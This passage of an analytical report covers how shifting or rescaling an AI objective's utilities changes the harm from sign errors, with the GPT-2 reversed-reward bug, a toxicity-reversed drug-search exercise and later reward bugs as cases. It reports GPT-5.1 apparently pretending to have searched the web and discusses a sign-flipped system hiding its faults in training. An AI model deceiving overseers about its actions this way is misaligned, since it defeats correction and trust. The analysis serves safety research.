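# How the zero point and scale of a utility function affect the harm from a misspecified objective

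## What the zero point and scale of a utility function are, and how an objective can be wrong

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent prefers the action with the highest expected number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose under uncertainty. Artificial intelligence researchers also use them to specify what a system should do. Designers write down an objective, or train one into the system, and the system acts to score well on it. An objective that differs from what the designers want is misspecified, and a capable system that pursues one may do great harm. In the most extreme case, the objective is correct except for a flipped sign, so the system tries to bring about the outcome its designers want least.

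Designers might try to reduce the harm from such mistakes by changing the numbers in the objective. They could give penalties less weight than rewards, so that a system with a flipped sign would gain less from causing the penalized outcomes. They could also move the zero point so that nothing the system might bring about counts as negative. Some of these changes have no effect on what an agent does, while others have a large and sometimes bad effect. Telling them apart takes a little utility theory.

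### What the numbers mean

Suppose an action can lead to several outcomes, each with a known probability. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … 

An even chance between an outcome worth 2 and an outcome worth 4 therefore has an expected utility of 3.

The standard account of where such numbers come from goes back to a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They asked when numbers could represent an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B (continuity).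 When two lotteries share a component, that component does not affect which one the agent prefers (independence). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can freely choose the utilities of the worst and best options, and the person's preferences then determine the rest. The encyclopedia illustrates this with someone who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then look for the gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is also three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

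So a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number *a* and add the same constant *b*, the new function represents the same preferences. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the new expected utility of any action is *a* × EU + *b*, so the ranking of actions stays the same. We need the theorem to show that no other kind of transformation preserves all the agent's preferences between gambles.

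The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that temperature scales have the same freedom. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Comparisons between temperature differences are the same on both scales. Saying that an outcome has negative utility, like saying that it is below zero outside, is informative only if we know where zero is.

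The theorem assumes continuity, which rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people think they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Designers who would accept no chance at all of some catastrophe have preferences that no finite utility can represent.

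### Four outcomes, valued twice

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Its numbers are this reference's own illustration, and so are all the calculations made from them below. The designers of an AI system value four outcomes as follows:

- a flourishing world: +100
- today's world: +10
- an empty world, with nobody left alive: 0
- mass suffering: −100

Today's world is the default outcome, what would happen if nobody ever ran the system.

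With these values, the designers would be indifferent between keeping today's world and accepting a 55% chance of flourishing with a 45% chance of mass suffering, since 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. Anyone who finds that gamble reckless would value mass suffering well below −100. Adding 100 to every value gives 200, 110, 100 and 0. No outcome is negative any more, but the designers are still indifferent at exactly 55%.

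All of this concerns the designers' utility, which measures harm. The agent's behaviour is driven by its own utility function, which differs from the designers' once something has gone wrong. If the agent turns today's world into mass suffering, the designers lose 110. If it empties the world, they lose 10 compared with the default, or 100 compared with the flourishing that a working system might have produced. Adding a constant to the designers' utility leaves all three losses unchanged.

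The utilities an agent assigns to outcomes don't measure how much harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about comparing two people, whose utilities have neither comparable levels nor comparable units without further assumptions. Two travellers can rank the three holidays identically, gambles included, while one regards the worst as a living hell and the other as slightly dull. Similarly, if a designer rescales the agent's utility for mass suffering from −100 to −1, the suffering is just as terrible. The change affects the amount of harm only if it changes what the agent does.

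### Kinds of fault

To describe most faults, we need a utility function with parts that can fail separately. Let G be the amount of good in people's lives and S the amount of suffering, and let the designers' utility be G − S. Flourishing has G = 100 and S = 0, today's world has G = 30 and S = 20, the empty world has G = 0 and S = 0, and mass suffering has G = 0 and S = 100. These outcomes have the same utilities as before. We also add an outcome used only here, a "mixed world" with G = 120 and S = 150, which the designers value at −30.

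A **whole sign error** makes the agent maximise the negative of its entire utility function. A **partial sign error** reverses the sign of one term and leaves the others intact. An objective with an **omitted attribute** lacks something the designers care about. An objective with a **wrong relative weight** includes everything they care about but counts one term too much or too little.

| Agent's objective | Flourishing | Today | Empty | Mass suffering | Mixed | Agent picks |
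|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: G − S | 100 | 10 | 0 | −100 | −30 | Flourishing |
| Whole sign error: −G + S | −100 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 30 | Mass suffering |
| Partial, suffering term reversed: G + S | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 270 | Mixed |
| Partial, good term reversed: −G − S | −100 | −50 | 0 | −100 | −270 | Empty |
| Suffering omitted: G | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 | Mixed |
| Suffering underweighted: G − 0.1S | 100 | 28 | 0 | −10 | 105 | Mixed |

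A sign error in the whole utility function makes the agent pursue the designers' worst outcome, because it reverses their ranking of outcomes. The effect of a partial sign error depends on which term it reverses. If it reverses the good term, the agent prefers an empty world, because both good and suffering now lower its utility. If it reverses the suffering term instead, the agent pursues as much as possible of both.

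The last two faults are milder because an agent that ignores or underweights suffering still chooses flourishing when the mixed world is unavailable. It goes wrong only when it can reach an outcome in which extra suffering comes with more of what it does count. The reversed suffering term is more dangerous because, even without the mixed world, flourishing and mass suffering both score 100, and anything could decide which one the agent chooses.

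### Four changes to the numbers

Adjusting an objective's numbers to make it safer could mean any of four operations. The table applies each one to the original four outcomes. The last column gives the smallest chance of flourishing at which the agent would give up today's world for a gamble between flourishing and mass suffering.

| Change | Flourishing | Today | Empty | Mass suffering | Chance required |
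|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 0 | −100 | 55% |
| Shift: add 100 to everything | 200 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 55% |
| Multiply negatives by 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | −1,000 | 92% |
| Multiply negatives by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 18% |
| Bend: take the square root of (utility + 100) | 14.1 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 | 74% |
| Floor at 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Shifting every value is an affine transformation, so it does nothing to the choice. The same would go for doubling every value.

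Multiplying only the negative values, however, makes the agent more cautious or more reckless, depending on the multiplier. This is the simplest form of asymmetric scaling, which treats values below zero differently from values above it. The position of zero, which has no effect on its own, now affects how strongly the agent avoids extinction. With zero at the empty world, multiplying the negatives by 10 leaves the empty world's value unchanged, and the agent would trade today's world for a 10% chance of flourishing and a 90% chance of an empty world. If zero is instead moved up to today's world before multiplying, the empty world's value goes from −10 to −100, and the agent requires about a 53% chance of flourishing before it takes the gamble.

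A nonlinear increasing transformation of a utility function changes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes but keeps their order. It need not depend on where zero is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even gamble between utilities of 2 and 4 has an expectation of 3, which beats the 2.5 expected from an even gamble between 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves all four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now has an expectation of 5 and is the better one.

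A floor gives the same lowest value to every outcome at or below a chosen level of badness. It is the only one of the four operations that removes a preference. After a shift, a stretch or a bend, mass suffering still has the lowest utility, so an agent whose whole utility function has the wrong sign will choose mass suffering if it can pick its outcome for certain. After a floor at 0, that agent is indifferent between mass suffering and an empty world. The working agent is also indifferent between them, which is why it accepts such bad odds in the last row.

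### Where the question came from

The worry about outcomes worse than extinction has a fairly clear source in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment. The paper proposes that the design of an artificial general intelligence should be far from any design whose outcome would be worse than everyone's quick death. If designers give a system their exact true values, V, one small error could make it maximise −V instead. A related problem arises if the system can be blackmailed, because the most effective threat against a system that represents V is to bring about the minimum of V.

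A design's closeness to a disastrous one is not in itself a reason for alarm. A calculator that returns 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that returns −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks that trying to prevent such errors may be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction, since anything powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from something that destroys it. But designers can do more about outcomes worse than extinction. Most simple objectives, pursued to the limit, would kill us but do nothing worse. To produce something worse, a system has to pick out a narrow region of very bad outcomes, and designers can avoid giving it the means to find that region.

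His preferred remedy is therefore to leave a full description of human values out of an early system, especially the parts that rank things below death. He considers adding a decoy term, a harmless event that the system would rank as worst of all, and also considers a system that learns from examples labelled by people. If the labellers put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse, the system has something very like a floor, although he allows that it might still work out the true V in some other way.

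Readers raised two objections in the comments on a copy of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One was that such a system, if forced to choose between extinction and something worse, would be indifferent between them. That is correct, and any floor has this drawback. How much it matters depends, as the reader said, on how often such choices arise. The other reader could not see how a system might learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, since value is mostly a matter of comparison. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports this to a point, because it does not divide utilities into good and bad ones. Still, a system can learn every comparison above some level and none below it, which is all the single label requires.

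The narrower question about weights is more recent. After OpenAI reported that a bug had reversed the reward of the language model GPT-2 during training, a LessWrong forum post, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, asked whether the same kind of error could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. The discussion continued in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread—August 2020* (2020), where one participant worried about an error affecting only the part of a reward function that specifies something bad. The participant wondered whether it would help to make the positive utility of good outcomes larger in magnitude than the negative utility of bad ones, but expressed little confidence in the idea.

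The proposal was thus aimed at a partial sign error, and it has some merit there. If the weight on suffering is cut to a tenth and the sign of that term is then reversed, the agent maximises G + 0.1S. Flourishing then scores 100 and mass suffering 10, whereas at full weight they were tied. The mixed world, however, scores 135 and still wins. If no sign flips, the reduced weight is itself an error, the one in the last row of the first table, and it makes a system that otherwise works correctly choose the mixed world. The reduced weight doesn't help against a whole sign error, because the agent then maximises −G + 0.1S and mass suffering ranks first with a score of 10.

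## Recorded cases of reversed objectives

The best-documented accidental sign error happened at OpenAI in 2019, while a team was training the language model GPT-2 to write cheerful prose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats the account almost word for word. The bug produced a lot of offensive text and no other reported harm. The reversed model still wrote fluent English, but of the kind that the human raters had been told to reject.

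### The GPT-2 sign error

The team showed people a book excerpt and four possible continuations, and asked them to pick the most positive and happy one. They used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any continuation a score, r. They then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning to make continuations with a high r more likely.

A language model that pursues such a number and nothing else soon stops writing English. The team demonstrated this with a run in which an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the reward, with the correct sign. One continuation included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing:

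R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the penalty's weight. The average of log(π/ρ) over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the team called this the KL penalty. The raters judged only the mood of the text, while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

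Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward would usually give incoherent text, the team explain, but the same bug also flipped the KL penalty, and the model therefore kept to natural language. This is puzzling at first, because reversing a penalty for leaving natural language ought to encourage the model to leave it. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Reversing R turns the penalty into a bonus, so the model scores best with strings that the original model would almost never write, and those are mostly gibberish. A second reversal of the KL term turns the bonus back into a penalty:

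−r − β log(π/ρ)

The equation suggests that the error reversed the mood term but left the fluency term intact. Neither account includes the faulty code, but the reported result is hard to explain any other way. Reversing both terms would have made the output much less offensive, because it would have destroyed the fluency as well.

Raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, and not to choose them even when the attitude was positive. The reversed model therefore quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", which is fair if "bad" is defined by the raters' instructions.

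The raters only picked the best of four continuations, so they could not record *how* bad an explicit one was. But a kind of text that loses every comparison gets a lower and lower r as training goes on, and nothing in the comparisons stops the fall. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. On that scale, raters could have given both gloomy and explicit text a 1, and reversing the objective would then not have favored the explicit text. The team dropped the ratings because good raters used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed.

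The penalty for unusual text was probably too weak to stop the reversed model from writing only explicit prose. For a fixed β, the team give the ideal model's probability for each continuation as proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). With r reversed, this becomes ρ × exp(−r/β), which favours low-rated text that the original model might plausibly have written. In the working sentiment runs, the team adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms). By this report's own calculation, that divergence allows a model to write exclusively in a style that the original would have produced about once in 22,000 attempts, since the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. GPT-2 had learned from a large sample of the web, and explicit prose was presumably more common than that.

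Nobody reran the bug with different numbers, so the case can't show whether another scale would have helped, but the formula answers part of the question. Moving the zero point would again have changed nothing, because a constant added to every r cancels out when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. The team had already placed zero at the average r of the original model's text. Dividing every r by ten would have kept the reversed model closer to ordinary prose if β had stayed fixed, but it would have weakened the working model in the same way. Where the team adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence, β would also have fallen by a factor of ten, cancelling the change. Moving only the low values of r closer together would have changed the reversed model's output, perhaps to a mix of gloomy and explicit passages, although the explicit ones would still have scored best.

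The team were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With one, any rater could have halted the training. This would help wherever raters see new output during a run, even if nobody foresaw the bug.

### A toxicity penalty turned into a reward

A second reversal was deliberate. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company. An arms control conference had invited the company to speak about how people might misuse artificial intelligence in drug discovery. The company's software normally penalised toxicity in the molecules it proposed. To prepare for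 the talk, staff made the software reward toxicity instead, and within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidates, though nobody made any of them.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational methods in cancer research, says the molecules' toxicity was predicted but never tested by experiment. King's College London calls them "highly toxic", which goes beyond this evidence. The exercise did show how easily someone could redirect the search, with little more than a change of sign, and how many candidates the redirected search would produce.

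The company had built its toxicity predictor to keep people safe. The software had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, and the same ability could guide a search towards them. This is why Yudkowsky advises leaving the worst outcomes out of an early system's values. A drug company can hardly follow that advice, because a program with no information about toxicity would propose dangerous medicines.

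A smaller weight on the penalty would not have helped in the drug case either, because the reversal was deliberate, and anyone who can reverse a term can also change its weight. Adjusting the numbers in an objective protects, at best, against accidents.

### Reward errors since 2025

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 appear to describe no second accident like the one with GPT-2. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because a brief mention in a long system card (the document that a laboratory publishes with a new model) could be overlooked, and engineers may never report a bug that they fix within an hour.

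Laboratories have also reported rewards that had the right sign but the wrong target. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses that did not use the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too.

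The goblin habit did little damage, but it lasted for months even though OpenAI was looking for odd verbal habits. OpenAI contrasts it with bugs that show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in some training measure. Reversing an entire reward would often produce such signs, but reversing one small term among dozens might be more like the goblin case, leaving a model that works well but has one unintended tendency.

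A forum user, Jayjader, gives a second-hand report of a reward bug with more serious effects, quoting a passage apparently from OpenAI. According to the passage, the bug rewarded superficial use of a web tool during training, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This reportedly made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. If the quotation is accurate, the effects of a simple coding mistake in a reward persisted through training and testing at a leading laboratory and reached the public.

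### Would testing catch a reversed objective?

People who worry about the GPT-2 bug usually have a far more capable system in mind. In the discussion under *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the most confident reply was that developers would see the problem early and switch the system off, "as OpenAI did in fact do". OpenAI's team slept through the run, so it did not catch the problem early. But this bug did not need to be caught quickly, and the commenter's main point was that a system in training would not learn fast enough to prevent anyone from stopping it.

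This commenter estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The commenter thought the system would most likely learn nothing, as had happened the many times they had made the same mistake. Another participant started at roughly one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that estimate by about a factor of ten during the discussion. This participant would not go much lower, because such a bug had already happened at a major company and greater care in future might reduce the risk only tenfold.

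Neither figure is based on a count. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many training runs could have had a sign error and how many did, including those that engineers fixed without reporting. If the first commenter's experience is typical, sign errors are common and nearly always harmless. The GPT-2 case shows that a model can remain competent when its objective is reversed, but it is on record because the researchers found it remarkable, so it is almost no evidence of how often this happens. The drug case doesn't help to estimate the rate.

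The claim that a reversal would damage the system's competence is better founded. Much of what a system learns from a reward is useful for almost any goal, such as exploring new strategies or writing code that runs. Reversing a term that encourages exploration would probably just stop the system from improving. One commenter expected a reversed reward to make a hypothetical program-writing successor to GPT-2 produce "garbage code or non-code". That seems right if the reward measures whether code works. The claim is less convincing when competence and goals have separate sources, as with GPT-2, whose English came from earlier training and from a penalty whose effect was not reversed.

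The first commenter's estimate of one in a million was for a system that starts out knowing nothing. The commenter thought a sign error could be dangerous if developers instead took a system that already knew a great deal and inserted a goal that it interpreted literally. But the commenter doubted that anyone would build AI this way, and thought that if they did, the difficulty of specifying any goal correctly would be the larger worry. Today's language models fall somewhere between these two cases. They acquire most of their knowledge before reinforcement learning begins, but training changes their behaviour gradually and nobody inserts a finished goal. Neither the estimate nor the warning about an inserted goal therefore applies directly to them.

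Test scores can also fail to reveal a faulty reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics using a form of reinforcement learning that normally rewards answers a program can check. Some models improved substantially even when the reward had little or negative correlation with the right answer. Developers who saw only the rising scores would have had no reason to suspect the reward. However, the result concerns mathematical ability, which the models may already have had before training. Text that raters find repellent would be much harder to overlook if somebody read it.

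A capable system might also hide the problem. One participant asked whether a sign-flipped system could behave well during training and turn on its developers afterwards. Someone replied that deception requires skills that take time to train, so the error would show before the system could conceal it. The participant objected that this would rule out all deception by an AI in training, which seems too strong. The reply is persuasive if the system starts with no skills and the sign is wrong from the first step, but it doesn't apply if the sign flips late in training, when the system may already have those skills.

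The error can also appear after deployment. Some systems keep learning while in use, from data that other programs supply. If a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no field in a database and forgets to update the program that reads it, a system that was working correctly can start learning to do the opposite. Tests before release cannot find this error because the error does not exist yet. The GPT-2 team could not monitor their system or stop it while they slept, but developers would have to be able to do both at any hour to catch an error of this kind.

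## When shifting or rescaling utility changes what an optimising agent does

If an error flips the sign of the designers' entire intended utility function U, the agent maximises −U and so seeks the outcome with the lowest U. Changing the utilities assigned to outcomes limits the harm only if it changes which outcome has the lowest U or what the agent will risk to reach it. The examples and calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

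### Rescaling leaves the minimum where it was

Let f be a strictly increasing function, so that f(a) < f(b) whenever a < b. Shifts, stretches and asymmetric scalings with positive multipliers are all strictly increasing. If o is the worst available outcome, with U(o) < U(x) for every other available outcome x, then f(U(o)) < f(U(x)), so o is still the worst. An agent that maximises −f(U) therefore picks the same outcome as one that maximises −U.

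In the four-outcome example, shrinking mass suffering from −100 to −1 gives the reversed agent these values: −100 for flourishing, −10 for today's world, 0 for an empty world and 1 for mass suffering. Mass suffering now leads the empty world by 1 instead of 100, but an agent that can choose its outcome with certainty will still choose it. To change that choice, designers have to give up the original order of the outcomes, for example by adding a floor or a decoy term.

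How strongly a reversed agent prefers mass suffering to an empty world does matter when it is uncertain of success. Suppose the agent can either empty the world for certain or attempt to cause mass suffering, and a failed attempt would let people regain control and build a flourishing world. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected utility under the original numbers is 100q − 100(1 − q). An empty world is worth 0, so the agent prefers the attempt whenever q is above 50%. After the shrinking, the attempt's expected utility is q − 100(1 − q), and q has to be above 100/101, or about 99%. An agent that expected an 80% chance of success would now empty the world instead, which is still a catastrophe but is 100 points better than mass suffering by the designers' values.

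But the same change makes a working agent reckless. It would choose a gamble between flourishing and mass suffering over an empty world whenever the chance of flourishing was above about 1%. Reversing a utility function reverses the ranking of gambles as well as outcomes, so the reversed agent refuses exactly those gambles that the working agent would accept. Designers therefore can't make the reversed agent more cautious without making the working agent less cautious. The protection also fades as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that is 99.9% sure of success will make the attempt anyway.

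### Reversing only the penalty

Asymmetric weights do better against a partial sign error. Suppose an agent can use one unit of resources to make one unit of good, P, or one unit of harm, N, and maximises P − kN, where k is the weight on the penalty.

| Fault | Agent maximises | All to good | All to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P − kN | 1 | −k | Good |
| Penalty reversed | P + kN | 1 | k | Good if k is below 1, harm if k is above 1 |
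| Good term reversed | −P − kN | −1 | −k | Resources unused |
| Whole function reversed | −P + kN | −1 | k | Harm for every positive k |

If only the penalty changes sign, an agent with k = 0.5 still puts everything into good, while one with k = 2 puts everything into harm. If the whole function changes sign, both agents put everything into harm, as would one with k = 0.001.

The dividing line is at 1 only because a unit of resources here can make either one unit of good or one unit of harm. If it could make h units of harm, the agent with a reversed penalty would get kh from making harm, so k would have to be below 1/h. If h were 1,000, a weight of 0.5 would give no protection. To choose a safe k, designers would need to know h in advance, even for ways of causing harm that they haven't thought of.

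The all-or-nothing result also depends on each extra unit of resources being as productive as the last. If good and harm each grow with the square root of the resources spent on them, an agent with a reversed penalty of weight k spends a share k²/(1 + k²) of its resources on harm. That share is 20% for k = 0.5 and about 1% for k = 0.1, so a small weight reduces the harm without eliminating it.

A small k makes the agent tolerate more harm, even when its utility function has the correct sign. The agent accepts up to 1/k units of harm for each unit of good. With k = 0.5, an agent that can produce 1 unit of good along with 1.5 units of harm scores this at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and goes ahead. Designers who weigh good and harm equally would score it at −0.5 and refuse.

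Whether a smaller penalty weight is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is offered bad bargains. If the penalty reverses, an agent with k = 0.5 produces 1 unit of good, whereas one with k just above 1, close to the designers' own weight, produces 1 unit of harm, so the smaller weight leaves the designers 2 units better off. If the penalty doesn't reverse, the smaller weight leaves them 0.5 units worse off each time the agent accepts a bad bargain. With one such offer in every run, the smaller weight is worthwhile only if the chance of a reversed penalty is above 20%. With one offer in every hundred runs, the threshold drops to about 0.25%. The proposal to make rewards larger than penalties therefore makes sense for an agent that rarely has to trade good against harm, but most useful agents have to do that all the time.

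### How small the risk of a sign error has to be

If no rescaling can save the designers from a whole sign error, they may want to know when the risk is small enough to run the agent at all. Let M be their utility for the best outcome the agent can reach, m their utility for the worst, and d their utility for the default outcome. Let p be the probability of a whole sign error. A working agent brings about M and a reversed one brings about m, so running the agent beats the default if

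(1 − p)M + pm > d

which we can rearrange to

p < (M − d)/(M − m).

In the four-outcome example, M is 100, d is 10 and m is −100, so p must be below 90/200, or 0.45. This is the 55% chance of flourishing from the earlier gamble, seen from the other side. The result is very sensitive to how bad mass suffering is:

| Designers' utility for mass suffering | Largest acceptable chance of a sign error |
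|---|---|
| −100 | 45% |
| −1,000 | 8.2% |
| −10,000 | 0.9% |
| −100,000 | 0.09% |

Adding a constant to every utility does not change the threshold, because the constant cancels in both M − d and M − m. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change it either, because the number cancels between the numerator and denominator. The formula uses only the designers' utilities, so changing the agent's utilities can raise the threshold only by making a reversed agent do something less bad, which raises m.

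The formula overstates the acceptable risk by assuming that a working agent achieves the best possible outcome, since a mediocre agent would justify less risk. It understates the acceptable risk by assuming that nobody stops a reversed agent. If developers catch some sign errors and switch the system off, they return to the default, so for small risks p needs to include only the errors that nobody catches. In the forum discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant's starting estimate of the risk was roughly one in 3,000. At that level, running the agent in the example would be worthwhile unless the designers scored mass suffering below about −270,000.

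### A threshold of one in a million

Brian Tomasik reaches a much stricter threshold in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He imagines a system that represents human values perfectly until an error flips the sign of its whole utility function. He calls this scenario SignFlip, a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix an error caused by a stray cosmic ray, and independent teams could each specify the same utility function to catch human mistakes.

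In SignFlip, the more exactly people specify their values, the worse the result. Tomasik compares this to the handling of a phishing email sent to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A campaign aide checked the email and replied that it was "legitimate", and the attackers got in. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no damage.

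His calculation concerns values that oppose suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain about one millionth of the suffering that could be created. An agent that minimised suffering could remove only that millionth, but a reversed agent would create the full amount. He concludes that if the probability of SignFlip is above one in a million, the existence of such values does more harm than good in expectation.

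This is an instance of the threshold formula. If we score the greatest possible suffering as −1 and no suffering as 0, then M is 0, m is −1 and d is −0.000001, so the threshold is 0.000001/1, or one in a million. Tomasik contrasts this with an agent that maximises paperclips. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips compared with the number that someone could make, so there is little room "to go down". With M at 1 and both d and m close to 0, the threshold is close to 100%, and somebody who cared only about paperclips could accept almost any risk of a sign error.

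The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good, but suspects that it is quite positive among people who can do further research on such questions. He is less sure about explicitly specifying it in an AI system. The threshold is also strict partly because the calculation gives no credit for anything good. If the best future is as far above zero as the worst is below it, M is 1 instead of 0, and the threshold rises to about 50%.

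Tomasik also asks whether someone who cares only about reducing suffering (a negative utilitarian) would be safer giving the system a classical utilitarian objective, which counts happiness as well. In SignFlip it would make no difference, because both objectives have the same minimum. In terms of P − kN, every positive k leads to harm. An objective that counted only happiness (k = 0) would be safer, since a reversed agent would have no reason to cause suffering. But a correctly signed agent with this objective would accept any amount of suffering for a little extra happiness.

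The safest objective depends on the fault. In Tomasik's other scenario, a system built to fill the universe with happy minds gets their design slightly wrong, so the minds suffer from severe mental illness. A negative utilitarian objective would be safest in this case, because a system designed only to reduce suffering would not create the minds.

### Whether there is more to lose than to gain

People often ask whether the worst achievable outcome is larger in size than the best. Put like that, the question has no answer, because adding 100 to every utility changes both sizes. We have to measure both from the same outcome. For the decision to run an agent, that should be the default, and we can then write the threshold as

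p < gain/(gain + loss)

where the gain is M − d and the loss is d − m. In the four-outcome example, the gain is 90 and the loss is 110. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the threshold is about 1%.

One reason to expect a larger loss is that a good life needs many things at once, such as health, company, fair treatment and something interesting to do, whereas severe pain alone can ruin a life. If so, an agent that created minds by accident and didn't care how they felt would probably create more misery than happiness. But a reversed agent aims at misery and a working agent aims at flourishing, so the number of ways a life can go wrong by accident matters much less when comparing them.

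A more relevant argument is that the same matter and energy might support more suffering than flourishing, because pain is entirely a state of mind, while much of what people value involves the world outside. But something complicated doesn't necessarily need more resources. A flourishing world might take far longer to design than a miserable one and then use about as much matter and energy to run. Those who think pleasure matters as much as pain can add that a mind built for pleasure should need no more resources than one built for pain.

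The argument from values is harder to answer than the one about resources. Many people would think a universe full of suffering insects terrible, and a universe full of happy insects hardly worth having. They have much more to lose than to gain, however few resources happiness takes, unlike someone who thinks a pleasure can fully make up for an equal pain. No measurement will settle this disagreement, and nobody has measured the resources needed either, so I wouldn't put much trust in a threshold of 45% or one in a million. Designers should probably allow for a loss many times larger than the gain.

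### When a shift does change behaviour

So far, each outcome has had a single utility. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually collects a reward at every step and maximises the total. If designers add a constant to the reward, the agent collects it once per step, so a long run gains more from the change than a short one.

An agent starts three steps from the exit of a maze. It gets −1 for each step, and the run ends when it reaches the exit or after ten steps.

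| Reward | Leave after 3 steps | Wander for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −3 | −10 |
| Add 2: +1 per step | 3 | 10 |
| Add 2 to the steps after the exit as well | 17 | 10 |

At −1 per step, the agent leaves the maze as soon as it can, because leaving after 3 steps totals −3 and wandering until time runs out at step 10 totals −10. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 3 and 10, so the agent wanders until time runs out. In this maze, the shift has the same effect as reversing the sign of every reward. The agent's behaviour changes because the shift doesn't apply to the seven steps it skips by leaving early, which still count as 0. If we add 2 to those steps too, leaving is worth 3 + 14 = 17, which beats wandering by 7, as it did before the shift.

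Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example, a small grid world in which any positive reward per step makes the agent avoid the goal. They point out that adding a constant to the reward is harmless if all possible runs from a given state have the same length, or if the task never ends. The constant causes trouble only when the agent's actions affect when the run ends.

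This problem affects systems that learn a reward from human choices. A common method shows people two equally long clips of behaviour and assumes they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Adding a constant to the reward at each step changes both totals by the same amount, so the choices carry no information about the constant, and the learned reward can end up with an arbitrary zero point. In grid worlds where runs could end early, Knox and colleagues found that this method performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction, with both simulated and human choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, which is to treat a finished run as continuing forever with a reward of 0 at each step. This gives the zero point a definite meaning. The issue did not arise with GPT-2, whose reward model scored each continuation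 as a whole.

### Which changes to a reward are safe

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions never change the best way to behave. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

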